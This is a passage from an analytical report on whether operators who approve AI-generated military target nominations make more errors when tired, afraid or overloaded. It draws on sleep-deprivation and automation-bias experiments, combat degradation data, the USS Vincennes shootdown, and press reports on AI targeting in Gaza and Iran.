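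Belenky and colleagues give a more alarming account of this experiment. They write that a rested team would check its map and question a call for fire on a hospital, but that after about 24 hours the teams had stopped updating the map and fired "without hesitation", whatever the target was.

Banderet's figures support part of this account, that a team loses track of the battle when it ignores position reports. But Belenky and colleagues write as if none of the teams still prepared targets promptly after a day, whereas two of the four kept up fairly well, and none left more than 9% of new targets unprepared in the first 36 hours. The officer of the least experienced team remained concerned about targets in restricted areas until he agreed to stop. Belenky and colleagues also do not say how many times the researchers called for fire on a hospital or how many teams complied, so the story is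 a plausible warning but can't be used to estimate an error rate for tired crews.

Teams that expected to work for 86 hours were already performing worse at 36 hours than teams that knew they would finish by 42. Banderet and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty itself impaired performance, though they cannot rule out differences in training and experience. If they are right, trials with a published finishing time understate fatigue in combat, where soldiers don't know when they will next rest.

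*Decision Making by Military Students Under Severe Stress* (Larsen, 2001) describes a Norwegian experiment that tested whether exhausted cadets would notice that an order had become unacceptable. After days of training with very little sleep, 44 cadets received an order to fire at what they had reason to think were dummies. Live people had taken the dummies' places, and the organisers had secretly disabled the weapons. About 59% of the cadets pulled the trigger.

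This experiment resembles a wrong nomination more closely than most shooting tests do, because someone in authority had already declared the targets legitimate. But it cannot show how much of the failure came from exhaustion, because rested cadets might also fire on a range where they expect dummies and trust the instructor. To isolate the effect of sleep loss, Larsen would have needed a rested group under the same order, which would have meant deceiving more people into believing they had shot at someone.

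### Fear and the decision to fire

Passi, Lukander and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress*, tested 45 Finnish conscripts before, during and after a simulated battle in two buildings. Some had slept normally, while the others had marched about 30 kilometres overnight. Both sides carried training pistols whose marking rounds probably hurt when they hit. The conscripts had to clear rooms, treat the wounded and capture people who did not resist.

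The researchers gave the conscripts two tests in breaks from the battle but did not score the shots fired in the buildings. In the more monotonous test, a light came on at irregular intervals for ten minutes, and the conscript pressed a button as fast as possible. Before the battle, the median response time was 300 milliseconds in the sleepless group and 269 in the rested group. The sleepless conscripts had a median of 8.5 lapses (responses slower than half a second), compared with one for the rested conscripts. The researchers classed the difference in speed as a large effect (*r* = 0.54) and the difference in lapses as a moderate one (*r* = 0.47).

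In the other test, digits flashed about once a second, and the conscript had to press a key for every digit except 3. Passi and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to shoot. The sleepless group wrongly pressed the key no more often than the rested group, and the battle did not significantly change either group's rate. Responses were on average about 38 milliseconds slower after the battle than before it.

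This result does not show that fear has no effect on such decisions. The digit test began about ten minutes after the conscripts had left the first building, when nobody was shooting at them. Their heart rates were still about nine beats a minute higher than before the battle, but they had started to recover. Because everyone went through the battle, with no comparison group, growing familiarity with the test could have hidden some harm.

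In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets at the officers while they decided whether to shoot. Under this threat, officers shot more often at surrendering suspects and aimed less accurately. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that frightened officers relied more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them.

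Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, shows why a trial should count these mistakes separately. Suppose each suspect gives off an impression of danger, which averages 0 for unarmed people and 3 for armed people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An officer fires whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, fear lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.2:

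| Threshold | Unarmed people shot | Armed people not shot | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 7.5% |

Shootings of unarmed people rise by about 70%, while the average error rate barely changes. Reporting only total errors, as in the summary of Smith's friend-or-foe test, could hide this change.

Threat can also impair memory. In 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues published a study of more than 500 US service members at military survival schools, where trainees spend time in a mock prisoner-of-war camp and undergo interrogation. A day after their release, the trainees tried to identify an interrogator they had seen face to face, at length and in good light. In live line-ups, about 30% correctly identified the interrogator from a physically confrontational session, compared with about 62% for a milder one.

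The effect of fear on memory matters less for an operator who still has the footage on screen than for information collected before a nomination. A patrol that comes under fire may later identify a man in a photograph as the one who shot at them. If intelligence staff enter that identification in a database without recording how frightened the witnesses were, even a well-rested operator may treat it as reliable evidence.

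### Busy people and automated advisers

Experiments on workload come closer to an operator's job because several include a machine that gives advice or warnings. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested volunteers who had to keep a marker on target, manage a fuel system and watch an automated engine monitor that sometimes failed. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it varied. In a follow-up, participants whose only task was to watch the monitor caught nearly all of the failures.

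So the participants could notice the failures but missed them when they had other things to do. A cadet who performs well in a trial that involves judging one picture at a time may do much worse while also answering a radio and tracking a convoy, particularly with software that has been dependable for weeks.

Good automation can also relieve workload. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (*Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, 2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot improved both their flying and their target search, because it freed their attention. But the automation in this experiment was reliable, so the result doesn't show whether busy pilots would catch automation mistakes.

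In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested imperfect advice in a simulated targeting task. Participants had to match friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure. Some had an aid that only organised the information, and others had one that recommended matches. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the more reliable version of the aid was wrong, accuracy fell further among participants given recommendations than among those given only organised information. With the less reliable version, accuracy fell in both groups. An operator who gets only a finished nomination may therefore be less able to catch a rare error than one who gets the sorted evidence and must draw the conclusion.

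People who make many similar decisions in quick succession also get into the habit of saying yes. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* describes a shooting simulation in which soldiers were supposed to fire at most targets and spare only a few. They fired at about 40% of the targets they should have spared, and the rate was high even without tiring mental work beforehand. As in the sleep experiments, the soldiers' aim did not indicate how good their judgment was, since mental fatigue did not significantly affect any measure of accuracy. Software that is usually right gives an operator a similar mix, with many targets to approve and few to reject.

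### Why two stressors may add up, multiply or cancel

Combat rarely brings one stressor at a time. Hinde, Wright and Walker (2026), in *Understanding stressors in combination*, reviewed how researchers study several at once and found relatively few experiments that do it in a way that separates the effects. Let $e_0$ be an operator's error rate when rested and safe, $e_S$ the rate when short of sleep, $e_T$ the rate under threat, and $e_{ST}$ the rate under both. The interaction is:

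$$I=e_{ST}-e_S-e_T+e_0$$

If $I$ is zero, the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If $I$ is positive, the combined effect is worse than that sum, which Hinde and colleagues call synergistic. If it is negative, the effect is milder, which they call antagonistic.

Suppose, in an invented example, that operators accept 5% of wrong nominations when rested and safe, 10% when short of sleep and 12% under threat. Experiments on each stressor alone are compatible with very different results for both together:

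| What happens when the stressors meet | Wrong nominations accepted |
|---|---|
| The increases add up | 17% |
| Each multiplies the error rate | 24% |
| Only the more severe one matters | 12% |
| They partly cancel out | below 12% |

Hinde and colleagues explain some of these patterns by how each stressor acts on the body. The effects of stressors that work through separate mechanisms often add up, while stressors with similar mechanisms tend to strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The effects of mild stressors also tend to add up, but as stressors become severe, the worst one may dominate. In a Norwegian field exercise, 24 soldiers slept less than two hours in more than four days. Some received 8,000 kilocalories a day and the others 1,500, but the extra food did not reduce the decline in physical performance. Sleep loss seems to have affected performance so strongly that relieving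 hunger made no difference.

One stressor can also offset another. In a pistol experiment that the review describes, inactive shooters were about 14% less accurate in the cold than at a comfortable temperature. After exercise, the cold no longer made a significant difference. But when the air was both cold and low in oxygen, as at high altitude, accuracy after exercise was 17% lower than in comfortable conditions.

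Sleep loss makes people drowsy and danger wakes them up, so a rocket alarm might briefly restore a tired analyst's alertness. Passi and colleagues expected a mock battle to do this for their sleepless conscripts, but the conscripts were still about 47 milliseconds slower than the rested group on the button test. They took that test about half an hour after the battle, when any boost may already have worn off.

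Sleep loss and hurry seem more likely to make each other worse. In the digit test, responding 100 milliseconds faster on average was associated with about 9 percentage points more wrong presses among rested conscripts and about 17 among sleep-deprived ones. So although the two groups made similar numbers of errors overall, speed seems to have increased errors nearly twice as much in the sleep-deprived group. But the conscripts chose their own pace, and those who rushed may have differed in other ways. Imposing a deadline on both groups would be a better test, and would resemble conditions in a unit whose software sets the pace.

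Field exercises cannot easily settle such questions because every soldier faces all the stressors at once. Separating the effects of two stressors requires four conditions: neither, each alone, and both. Hinde and colleagues describe an experiment that used this design with firefighters, who had normal or short sleep and normal or hot temperatures during a simulated three-day deployment. The two stressors together reduced mental performance more than either alone, but the published results make it hard to tell whether the effects added up or multiplied.

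With three stressors, such as sleep loss, threat and workload, there are eight conditions, and each needs many decisions. In the example above, an 80% chance of distinguishing 24% from the additive prediction of 17% would require about 680 decisions on wrong nominations in each of the four conditions. If one nomination in ten is wrong, that means about 6,800 nominations per condition, and more if some participants are consistently better than others. Small stress experiments can show that a combination is harmful, but they rarely have enough data to show how the stressors' effects combine.

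### Riflemen and operators at a distant screen

A rifleman who waits too long may be shot, and firing can remove the danger, so fear can lead directly to wrongful shootings. The police facing the cannon were in the same situation. An analyst who studies drone footage from another continent is in no such danger and gains no safety by approving a strike. The effect found in the police is therefore probably much smaller for that analyst.

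Many operators fall between the two. An artillery team works just behind the front, and the crew of the USS Vincennes sat at screens on a ship that could be hit. A distant operator may also watch on a live feed as friendly soldiers come under fire. Fear for others could push an operator towards approving a strike, as fear for oneself does, but neither the mock battle nor the police experiment tested this.

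Findings on fatigue carry over more easily, since sleep loss affects people both in the field and in an office. How much sleep people lose may depend more on rank than on distance from the front. At the US Army's National Training Center, Belenky and colleagues found that soldiers in squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while staff at battalion and brigade headquarters slept little more than four. The officers who approve strikes may thus be more tired than the soldiers who carry them out, and a trial that tests headquarters staff after a normal night's sleep would not reproduce that fatigue.

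Targeting software also changes how tiredness affects an operator's work. Sleep loss does the most harm to dull tasks that need constant attention, such as searching hours of footage unaided. Software that finds the vehicles and leaves the operator to make the decisions may make the work more absorbing and so reduce the effects of tiredness. But if nearly every nomination is right, approving them becomes dull as well, and the operator may stop looking closely.

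None of the experiments on soldiers described here asked tired or frightened people to check nominations from AI. The closest match is a civilian study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011), in which participants managed a simulated technical system by day and then through a night without sleep. Some had an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers reported that participants were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias when short of sleep.

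People who know they are tired may double-check because they no longer trust themselves, which is the opposite of the rubber-stamping that critics of military AI expect. But they might not do so with a queue of nominations and a commander waiting, because double-checking takes time. Banderet's artillery teams also used their double-check procedures to stay accurate when tired, which slowed them down.

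## Weapon crews in trials and in battle

No experiment can put crews under real fire, so researchers have to look for its effects in the records of battles. David Rowland, an analyst at Britain's Defence Operational Analysis Establishment, compared such records with field trials to find out how much less effective weapons are when the enemy shoots back. His results concern hitting targets, but an operator must first identify them. One of the best-recorded cases of identification under fire is the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, because the ship's computers stored both the aircraft's flight path and the buttons the crew pressed.

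### Rifle fire in trials and in battle

In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, the American military historian Trevor Dupuy (1990) explains what led Rowland to the subject. In British field trials, soldiers fired lasers instead of bullets, and the defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped an attack, even after analysts had marked down the rifles' proving-ground performance to allow for field conditions. In real battles, attacks usually succeeded. Rowland collected data on more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two world wars, and found that small arms were a further seven to ten times less effective in combat.

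To match a battle to a trial, an analyst needs the same measure from both. For defensive rifle fire, a natural choice is the number of attackers hit per rifle:

$$d=\frac{\text{attackers hit per rifle in battle}}{\text{attackers hit per rifle in a comparable trial}}$$

In an invented example, 30 riflemen hit 60 attackers in a trial, but 30 riflemen hit only eight in a battle over similar ground with similar numbers. Then $d$ is 8/60, or about 0.13, a 7.5-fold drop in hits. The result depends heavily on whether the trial is comparable to the battle, because more attackers mean more targets and so more hits per rifle. The battle records must also distinguish rifle casualties from shell casualties.

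Dupuy gives two versions of the finding. In his 1990 talk, small arms lose a "comparable" share of their effectiveness between the proving ground and the field trial, before the seven- to tenfold loss between the trial and battle. Together, the two losses would leave them with 1/49 to 1/100 of their proving-ground effectiveness. Elsewhere he writes that small arms in battle had between a seventh and a tenth of their theoretical effectiveness in total. The first version fits better with Rowland's reason for starting the study, since weapons still stopped the attacks in trials that already allowed for field conditions.

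Dupuy attributes the gap to fear, though he notes that Rowland did not try to explain it. Fatigue alone probably doesn't explain it. By a rule of thumb Dupuy published in 1979, a unit loses 5% of its fresh effectiveness with each day of fighting but never falls below half. Even a drop to half would leave a 3.5- to 5-fold loss unexplained.

Some of the remainder may have causes other than stress. A laser reaches its target instantly and in a straight line, so soldiers in a trial do not have to allow for a bullet's drop or flight time. Attackers in a real battle may have artillery that forces the defenders to take cover. Commanders also tend to avoid attacks that look hopeless, whereas trials go ahead as scheduled. This alone would make attacks succeed more often in real battles than in trials. Rowland's *The effect of combat degradation on the urban battle* (1991) extends the comparison to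 towns and discusses two further influences, surrender and combat experience.

The records are also sparse. Salt (2016), in *Small Arms, Small Data*, found only 83 usable data points on shooting accuracy in 19 sources, and these include police shootings, range trials and qualification scores as well as combat.

Dupuy concludes that field exercises are useless for checking whether a model of combat is realistic, but a large gap between trials and battle does not by itself show this. If trials always exaggerated effectiveness eightfold, analysts could divide by eight. The range from seven to ten is narrower than the twofold error that Dupuy accepts in historical data. Trials would be useless if the factor changed unpredictably from one kind of battle to another.

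### The few crews that did most of the work

Dupuy also takes the one-seventh figure as support for S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian who claimed that only about 15% of infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War. Later historians showed that Marshall could not have done the interviews he cited for this claim, and a New Zealand study found that most soldiers did fire. The agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence in any case, because effectiveness depends on both how many soldiers fire and how well they shoot. It would fall to about a seventh if only 15% fired but shot almost as well as in a trial, or if 90% fired but shot only 16% as well.

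A milder version of Marshall's idea has better support. Rowland and Speight (1999) reviewed the evidence on how combat degrades skills and concluded that only a modest proportion of crews operating weapons such as machine guns and anti-tank guns can be relied on to contribute fully in battle. Some of the others contribute occasionally, and some do nothing. The seven- to tenfold figure that Dupuy reports is for small arms, and a gun crew may behave differently from a lone rifleman because its members can see whether a colleague has stopped working. Rowland and A. Richardson also wrote a paper on how heroism affects combat effectiveness for ISMOR, a symposium on military operational research.

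Suppose a fifth of crews fight as well in battle as in a trial, three-tenths fight a quarter as well, and half do nothing. Average effectiveness in battle is then 27.5% of the trial level, and the best fifth of crews accounts for 73% of the total. A study that followed four randomly chosen crews into battle would have a 41% chance of including none from that fifth.

Operators could differ just as much, with a few checking every nomination and the rest approving them without checking. If so, a force would learn more by testing many operators on a moderate number of nominations each than by testing a few operators on a large number each. It should also publish the spread of their error rates, because few operators would be close to the average.

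### Applying the factor to identification

Rowland's research doesn't show how to apply his factor of seven to error rates from a targeting trial, because he measured how much damage soldiers did to the enemy, which has no upper limit of 100%. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8.3% of the time. Multiplying that rate by seven gives 58%, but multiplying the matched civilians' 18.2% by seven gives 127%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds of an error by seven instead gives 39% for the cadets, and dividing their rate of correct decisions by seven gives an error rate of 87%.

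The causes differ too. In the Dutch police experiment, officers under threat shot more often at people who were surrendering. If fear mainly kept riflemen behind cover, wrongful shootings would fall in battle along with hits, because a rifleman who stays behind cover hits fewer enemies but also fewer friends and bystanders. The sleep experiments also showed that aim and judgment can fail separately.

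Rowland's comparison is therefore a good reason to doubt that error rates from calm trials hold in combat, but it does not show what the combat error rates are.

### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship had never been in combat before. Its officers knew that Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and they had been warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

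The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and received their transponder codes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the flight from data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. Times below are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

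| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | still climbing | First radio warning to the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
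| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in the minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds into the minute |

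Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft had climbed steadily throughout and stayed inside its civilian air corridor.

The crew made two separate mistakes. The first was identifying the airliner as an F-14. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read transponder codes did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, and it stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The investigators think it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The timetable did not help correct the mistake because the flight had left 27 minutes late.

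The second mistake was reporting that the aircraft was descending. These reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on a senior air-defence officer, who relied on what the operator was shouting. The officer could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him, but later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people he trusted. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

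One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship had to turn sharply at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the room. Recorded button presses show that one operator pressed the button for requesting missile guidance more than 20 times before the air-defence coordinator had completed the authorisation. The coordinator pressed the wrong buttons five times when prompted on screen to select a weapon. But this officer was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training, so the mistakes can't be attributed to stress alone.

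### What the investigators said about stress and expectation

The data tapes contradicted the crew's testimony so sharply that the investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy. The US Department of Defense report draws on their advice to suggest "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the operator may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the belief that an F-14 was attacking. It says that stress, fixation on a task and distortion of data "may have played a major role". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went slightly further and said that combat stress had probably contributed.

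The investigators also offered a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The operator may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude. Alternatively, the operator may have confused the two numbers on the display. Stress makes such slips more likely, but calm people with no expectations about an aircraft also make them.

A mix-up of track numbers is another possibility. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131. Three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. The investigators established that the data link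 had not confused the two tracks, but anyone who entered the old number would still have read the wrong aircraft's data. If this happened, clearer track numbering might have helped more than training against stress.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at that distance could have attacked even while climbing.

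The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was the closest to a comparison group. At least one of them judged from the transponder code that the aircraft was an airliner, and the ship's captain decided it was no threat. The Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time, which fits the stress explanation. But the airliner was also not flying towards the Sides, so the ship's captain had less reason to see an attack. With only one ship in each situation, the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

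### Had Aegis identified an airliner?

The investigation does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify aircraft types, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. An operator had labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" under standing orders for aircraft coming from Iran.

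Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending only a Mode III code, both consistent with an airliner. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on this information alone. But military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, and nothing on the screens ruled out an F-14.

The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the crew had no machine recommendation to refuse. They believed one machine reading, the Mode II code, and attached it to the wrong aircraft, then failed to check another reading that was right. A trial that records only whether participants accept or reject a recommendation would miss both mistakes. To catch them, a trial would have to give a team raw sensor data and record what its members tell one another.

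### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The investigators recommended research on stress among crews of ships with complex systems, and Crist suggested that battle simulations should measure how overload affects participants. The Navy followed up with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which two of its laboratories ran in San Diego and Orlando. It aimed to find training methods and displays that would help teams in a ship's combat information centre, the room from which the Vincennes crew had fought.

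The test subjects included naval officers and enlisted sailors. In San Diego, they defended a ship against possible air attack in a simulated combat information centre while computers recorded each person's actions. The researchers raised the pressure by adding work and making the evidence ambiguous, and they could also degrade the simulated sensors. Researchers in Orlando developed a simpler laboratory task based on interviews and observations in real combat information centres.

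One experiment tested training that taught teams to adapt and coordinate when pressure rose. A detailed review of the data found that the training significantly changed team performance, but the findings on stress level were inconclusive. The high-stress scenarios may have been too mild, or the experiment too small to detect their effect. Either way, the result supports this kind of training for busy teams in a simulator but provides little evidence of how well it would work in battle.

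The programme also produced a decision-support system with six modules. Officers could use it to list possible explanations for the evidence about an aircraft and compare how plausible they were. On the Vincennes, such a display might have shown that a steady climb fitted an airliner better than an attacking fighter. It would not have helped if its evidence had included the false report of a descent, or if the crew had not looked at it.

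### Disasters without a denominator

The Vincennes case is well known because it ended in disaster. Crews who hesitate, look again and hold their fire are rarely investigated at length. If researchers study only disasters, they cannot tell whether stress makes mistakes more likely or is simply present whenever people shoot.

Suppose nine in ten mistaken shootings happen while the crew is under attack. If nine in ten of all decisions about whether to shoot are also made under attack, then being under attack does not raise the risk of a mistaken shooting. If only half of them are, the risk is nine times as high under attack as otherwise. Telling which is the case requires also counting the decisions that did not end in a mistaken shooting.

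Records of the disasters can also be wrong. The ship's crew first reported shooting down an F-14, and later reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe initially told the press it had been diving outside its air corridor. Without the data tapes, historians would have relied mostly on the crew's memories, several of which agreed with one another. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet when the missiles struck, but investigators found that the airliner passed through that height about half a minute later, as it fell. Most of the Rowland battles predate such recordings, so analysts cannot check accounts of them in the same way.

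A single case can still refute a general claim. The crew of the Vincennes made a fatal misidentification even though the ship had passed its training exercises and its sensors worked, so the two together are not enough to prevent such an error. Dupuy writes that in the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters in Europe ran a combat model on the German invasion of 1940, and in the result the Allies reached the Rhine. After some adstments to the model, they reached Berlin. The analysts concluded that the historical example was worthless, although the mismatch with a single campaign was enough to show that something was wrong with the model.

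Calculating an error rate requires counting the uneventful cases as well as the disasters. The Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in 1988, and American ships regularly challenged aircraft by radio. The Vincennes investigators analyzed the challenges and warnings from the month before the shootdown. A force that kept a similar record of every target nomination, including those its operators refused, would have the denominator for an error rate, which a list of disasters can't provide.

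## Tempo and rules of engagement in Gaza and Iran

Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published a log of the nominations its operators accepted and refused in Gaza or Iran. Most accounts of how those operators worked come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the rest come from official statements, which contain few numbers. These accounts give some idea of the conditions a trial would have to reproduce, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

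### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli database that analyses surveillance data such as people's social connections and movements. According to press reports summarised in Ynet's *The first AI war?*, it gives each person a score from 1 to 100 and marks anyone above a threshold as a military target.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans in this way, with little human oversight. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war had blanket approval to adopt the lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., possibly the same person,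 who described verifying a target for "just a few seconds".

The 20-second figure is therefore an anonymous person's recollection of a typical case, not a measurement. It may also describe only some units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, warns that targeting procedures probably varied between sectors and commanders.

If the account is right, what the operator checks matters at least as much as how long the check takes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats +972's figure that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, and reports put the number of names on the list at 37,000. Together, these imply about 3,700 wrong names. Checking that a target is male would remove any women among them, but none of the wrongly marked men. A two-minute check would be no better than a 20-second one if the operator still had to establish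 only the target's sex.

The Israeli military replied that the software's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. This does not contradict Abraham's sources, because an operator who approves a strike after 20 seconds has still made the decision. Approval times and the number of refusals would help settle the dispute, and only the military could publish them.

### Thresholds set by commanders

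In December 2024 the Washington Post published a longer investigation of Israeli targeting, which the NZ Herald reprinted and Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* summarises. The Post drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Three interviewees said that before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

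When the military ran low on targets during the war, it used another system, the Gospel, to generate hundreds of new ones. The Gospel recommends objects such as tunnels and rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the target bank. This is more review than Abraham describes for Lavender.

The rules on civilian deaths reportedly changed much more than the review procedure. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the military accepted one civilian death for a senior militant in 2014. Breaking the Silence, a group that collects soldiers' testimony, says the number rose to 15 for a low-ranking militant in the recent war, and the New York Times reported a number closer to 20. The military says its assessments comply with international law and that "if anything" its AI tools have reduced collateral damage.

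Suppose an operator correctly identifies a junior fighter in a house and counts 12 civilian neighbours. The operator must refuse the strike if the limit is one civilian, but may approve it if the limit is 15. A trial that counts only misidentifications would score both decisions as perfect, although the second could kill 12 civilians.

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The second claim fits the Post's reporting on looser rules, but the first needs more support than Ynet's summary provides, because the summary includes no approval times. Quick decisions are also compatible with low confidence thresholds, since a commander who accepts low confidence has little reason to insist on a long check.

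### More than 13,000 targets in Iran

*Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey's article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives two measures of the American campaign's pace. US officials credited AI tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. The daily figures differ partly because software can generate targets that nobody strikes, and partly because the opening day, with more than 1,000 strikes, was far busier than the average.

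Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), confirmed publicly that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), he did not name them. He said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He was describing the time taken to process data, not to approve a strike, so his statement is not evidence that American operators worked at the pace Abraham describes.

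Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that CENTCOM used Maven extensively and got information to senior commanders in minutes. *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026) cites American media reports that the command also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyse intelligence, identify targets and run simulations. None of these accounts includes the number of nominations that operators refused.

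Counts of civilian deaths cannot fill that gap. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. Such a total includes both people killed because someone misidentified them and people killed beside a correctly identified target. Israel was also bombing Iran, so dividing the deaths by the number of American targets would not give an American error rate.

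### Minutes per nomination

The time available for each check depends on how many nominations arrive and how many people share them:

$$\text{minutes per nomination}=\frac{\text{people on duty}\times\text{minutes in the day}}{\text{nominations per day}\times\text{people who check each one}}$$

A hypothetical team of ten people works 12-hour shifts, with five on duty at any time, and receives 1,000 nominations a day. The team has 5 × 1,440 = 7,200 working minutes a day, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If two people have to check every nomination separately, each of them has 3.6 minutes. Meals, briefings, radio calls and handovers reduce that time further.

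| Conditions for the same team | Minutes per check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations a day, one checker each | 7.2 |
| 1,000 a day, two checkers each | 3.6 |
| 1,000 a day, two checkers each, a third of the shift lost to other duties | 2.4 |
| 500 nominations within four hours, one checker each | 2.4 |
| 342 a day (the average number of strikes in Iran), one checker each | 21 |

A daily average can hide the hours in which mistakes are most likely. The team in the fourth row might have had plenty of time that night, but it needed the time in the afternoon. The last row probably overstates the time available for each target, because it counts only targets that American forces struck. If operators rejected half of the nominations, they had to check 684 a day and had about 10.5 minutes for each.

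The size of the real teams is not public, so the table cannot show how much time American operators had. CENTCOM also did not have to check every target on the day of the strike. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), Cooper said the results came from "months of careful planning". Staff may have checked many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, and had far less time for a mobile launcher that appeared on the tenth day.

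The same arithmetic casts doubt on the idea that operators in Gaza had to hurry because there were so many names. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, which the hypothetical team would finish in less than two days. At 7.2 minutes per name, the team would need 37 days. An army at war could have found ten more people, or waited a few weeks to get to the lowest-ranking suspects. If the checks really took 20 seconds, the more likely reason is that commanders didn't require longer ones.

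One exception is a further Israeli system that, according to press reports, alerted operators when a marked person entered a particular house. The army could have taken weeks to verify a name, but an operator would have had only as long as the person stayed inside to find out who else was there. A trial that measures only overall approval time would miss the difference in time available for these two checks.

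### How orders and expectations change the threshold

Operators can start approving more wrong nominations without seeing any less clearly. Let $p$ be the probability, in the operator's judgment, that a nomination is right. Let $C$ be the harm of striking a wrong target and $B$ the harm of leaving a real one alone, as the operator's orders and superiors weigh them. Approving makes sense when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means:

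$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

The operator should be at least 90% sure before striking if a wrong strike counts as nine times as bad as a missed target, and at least 50% sure if the two count equally.

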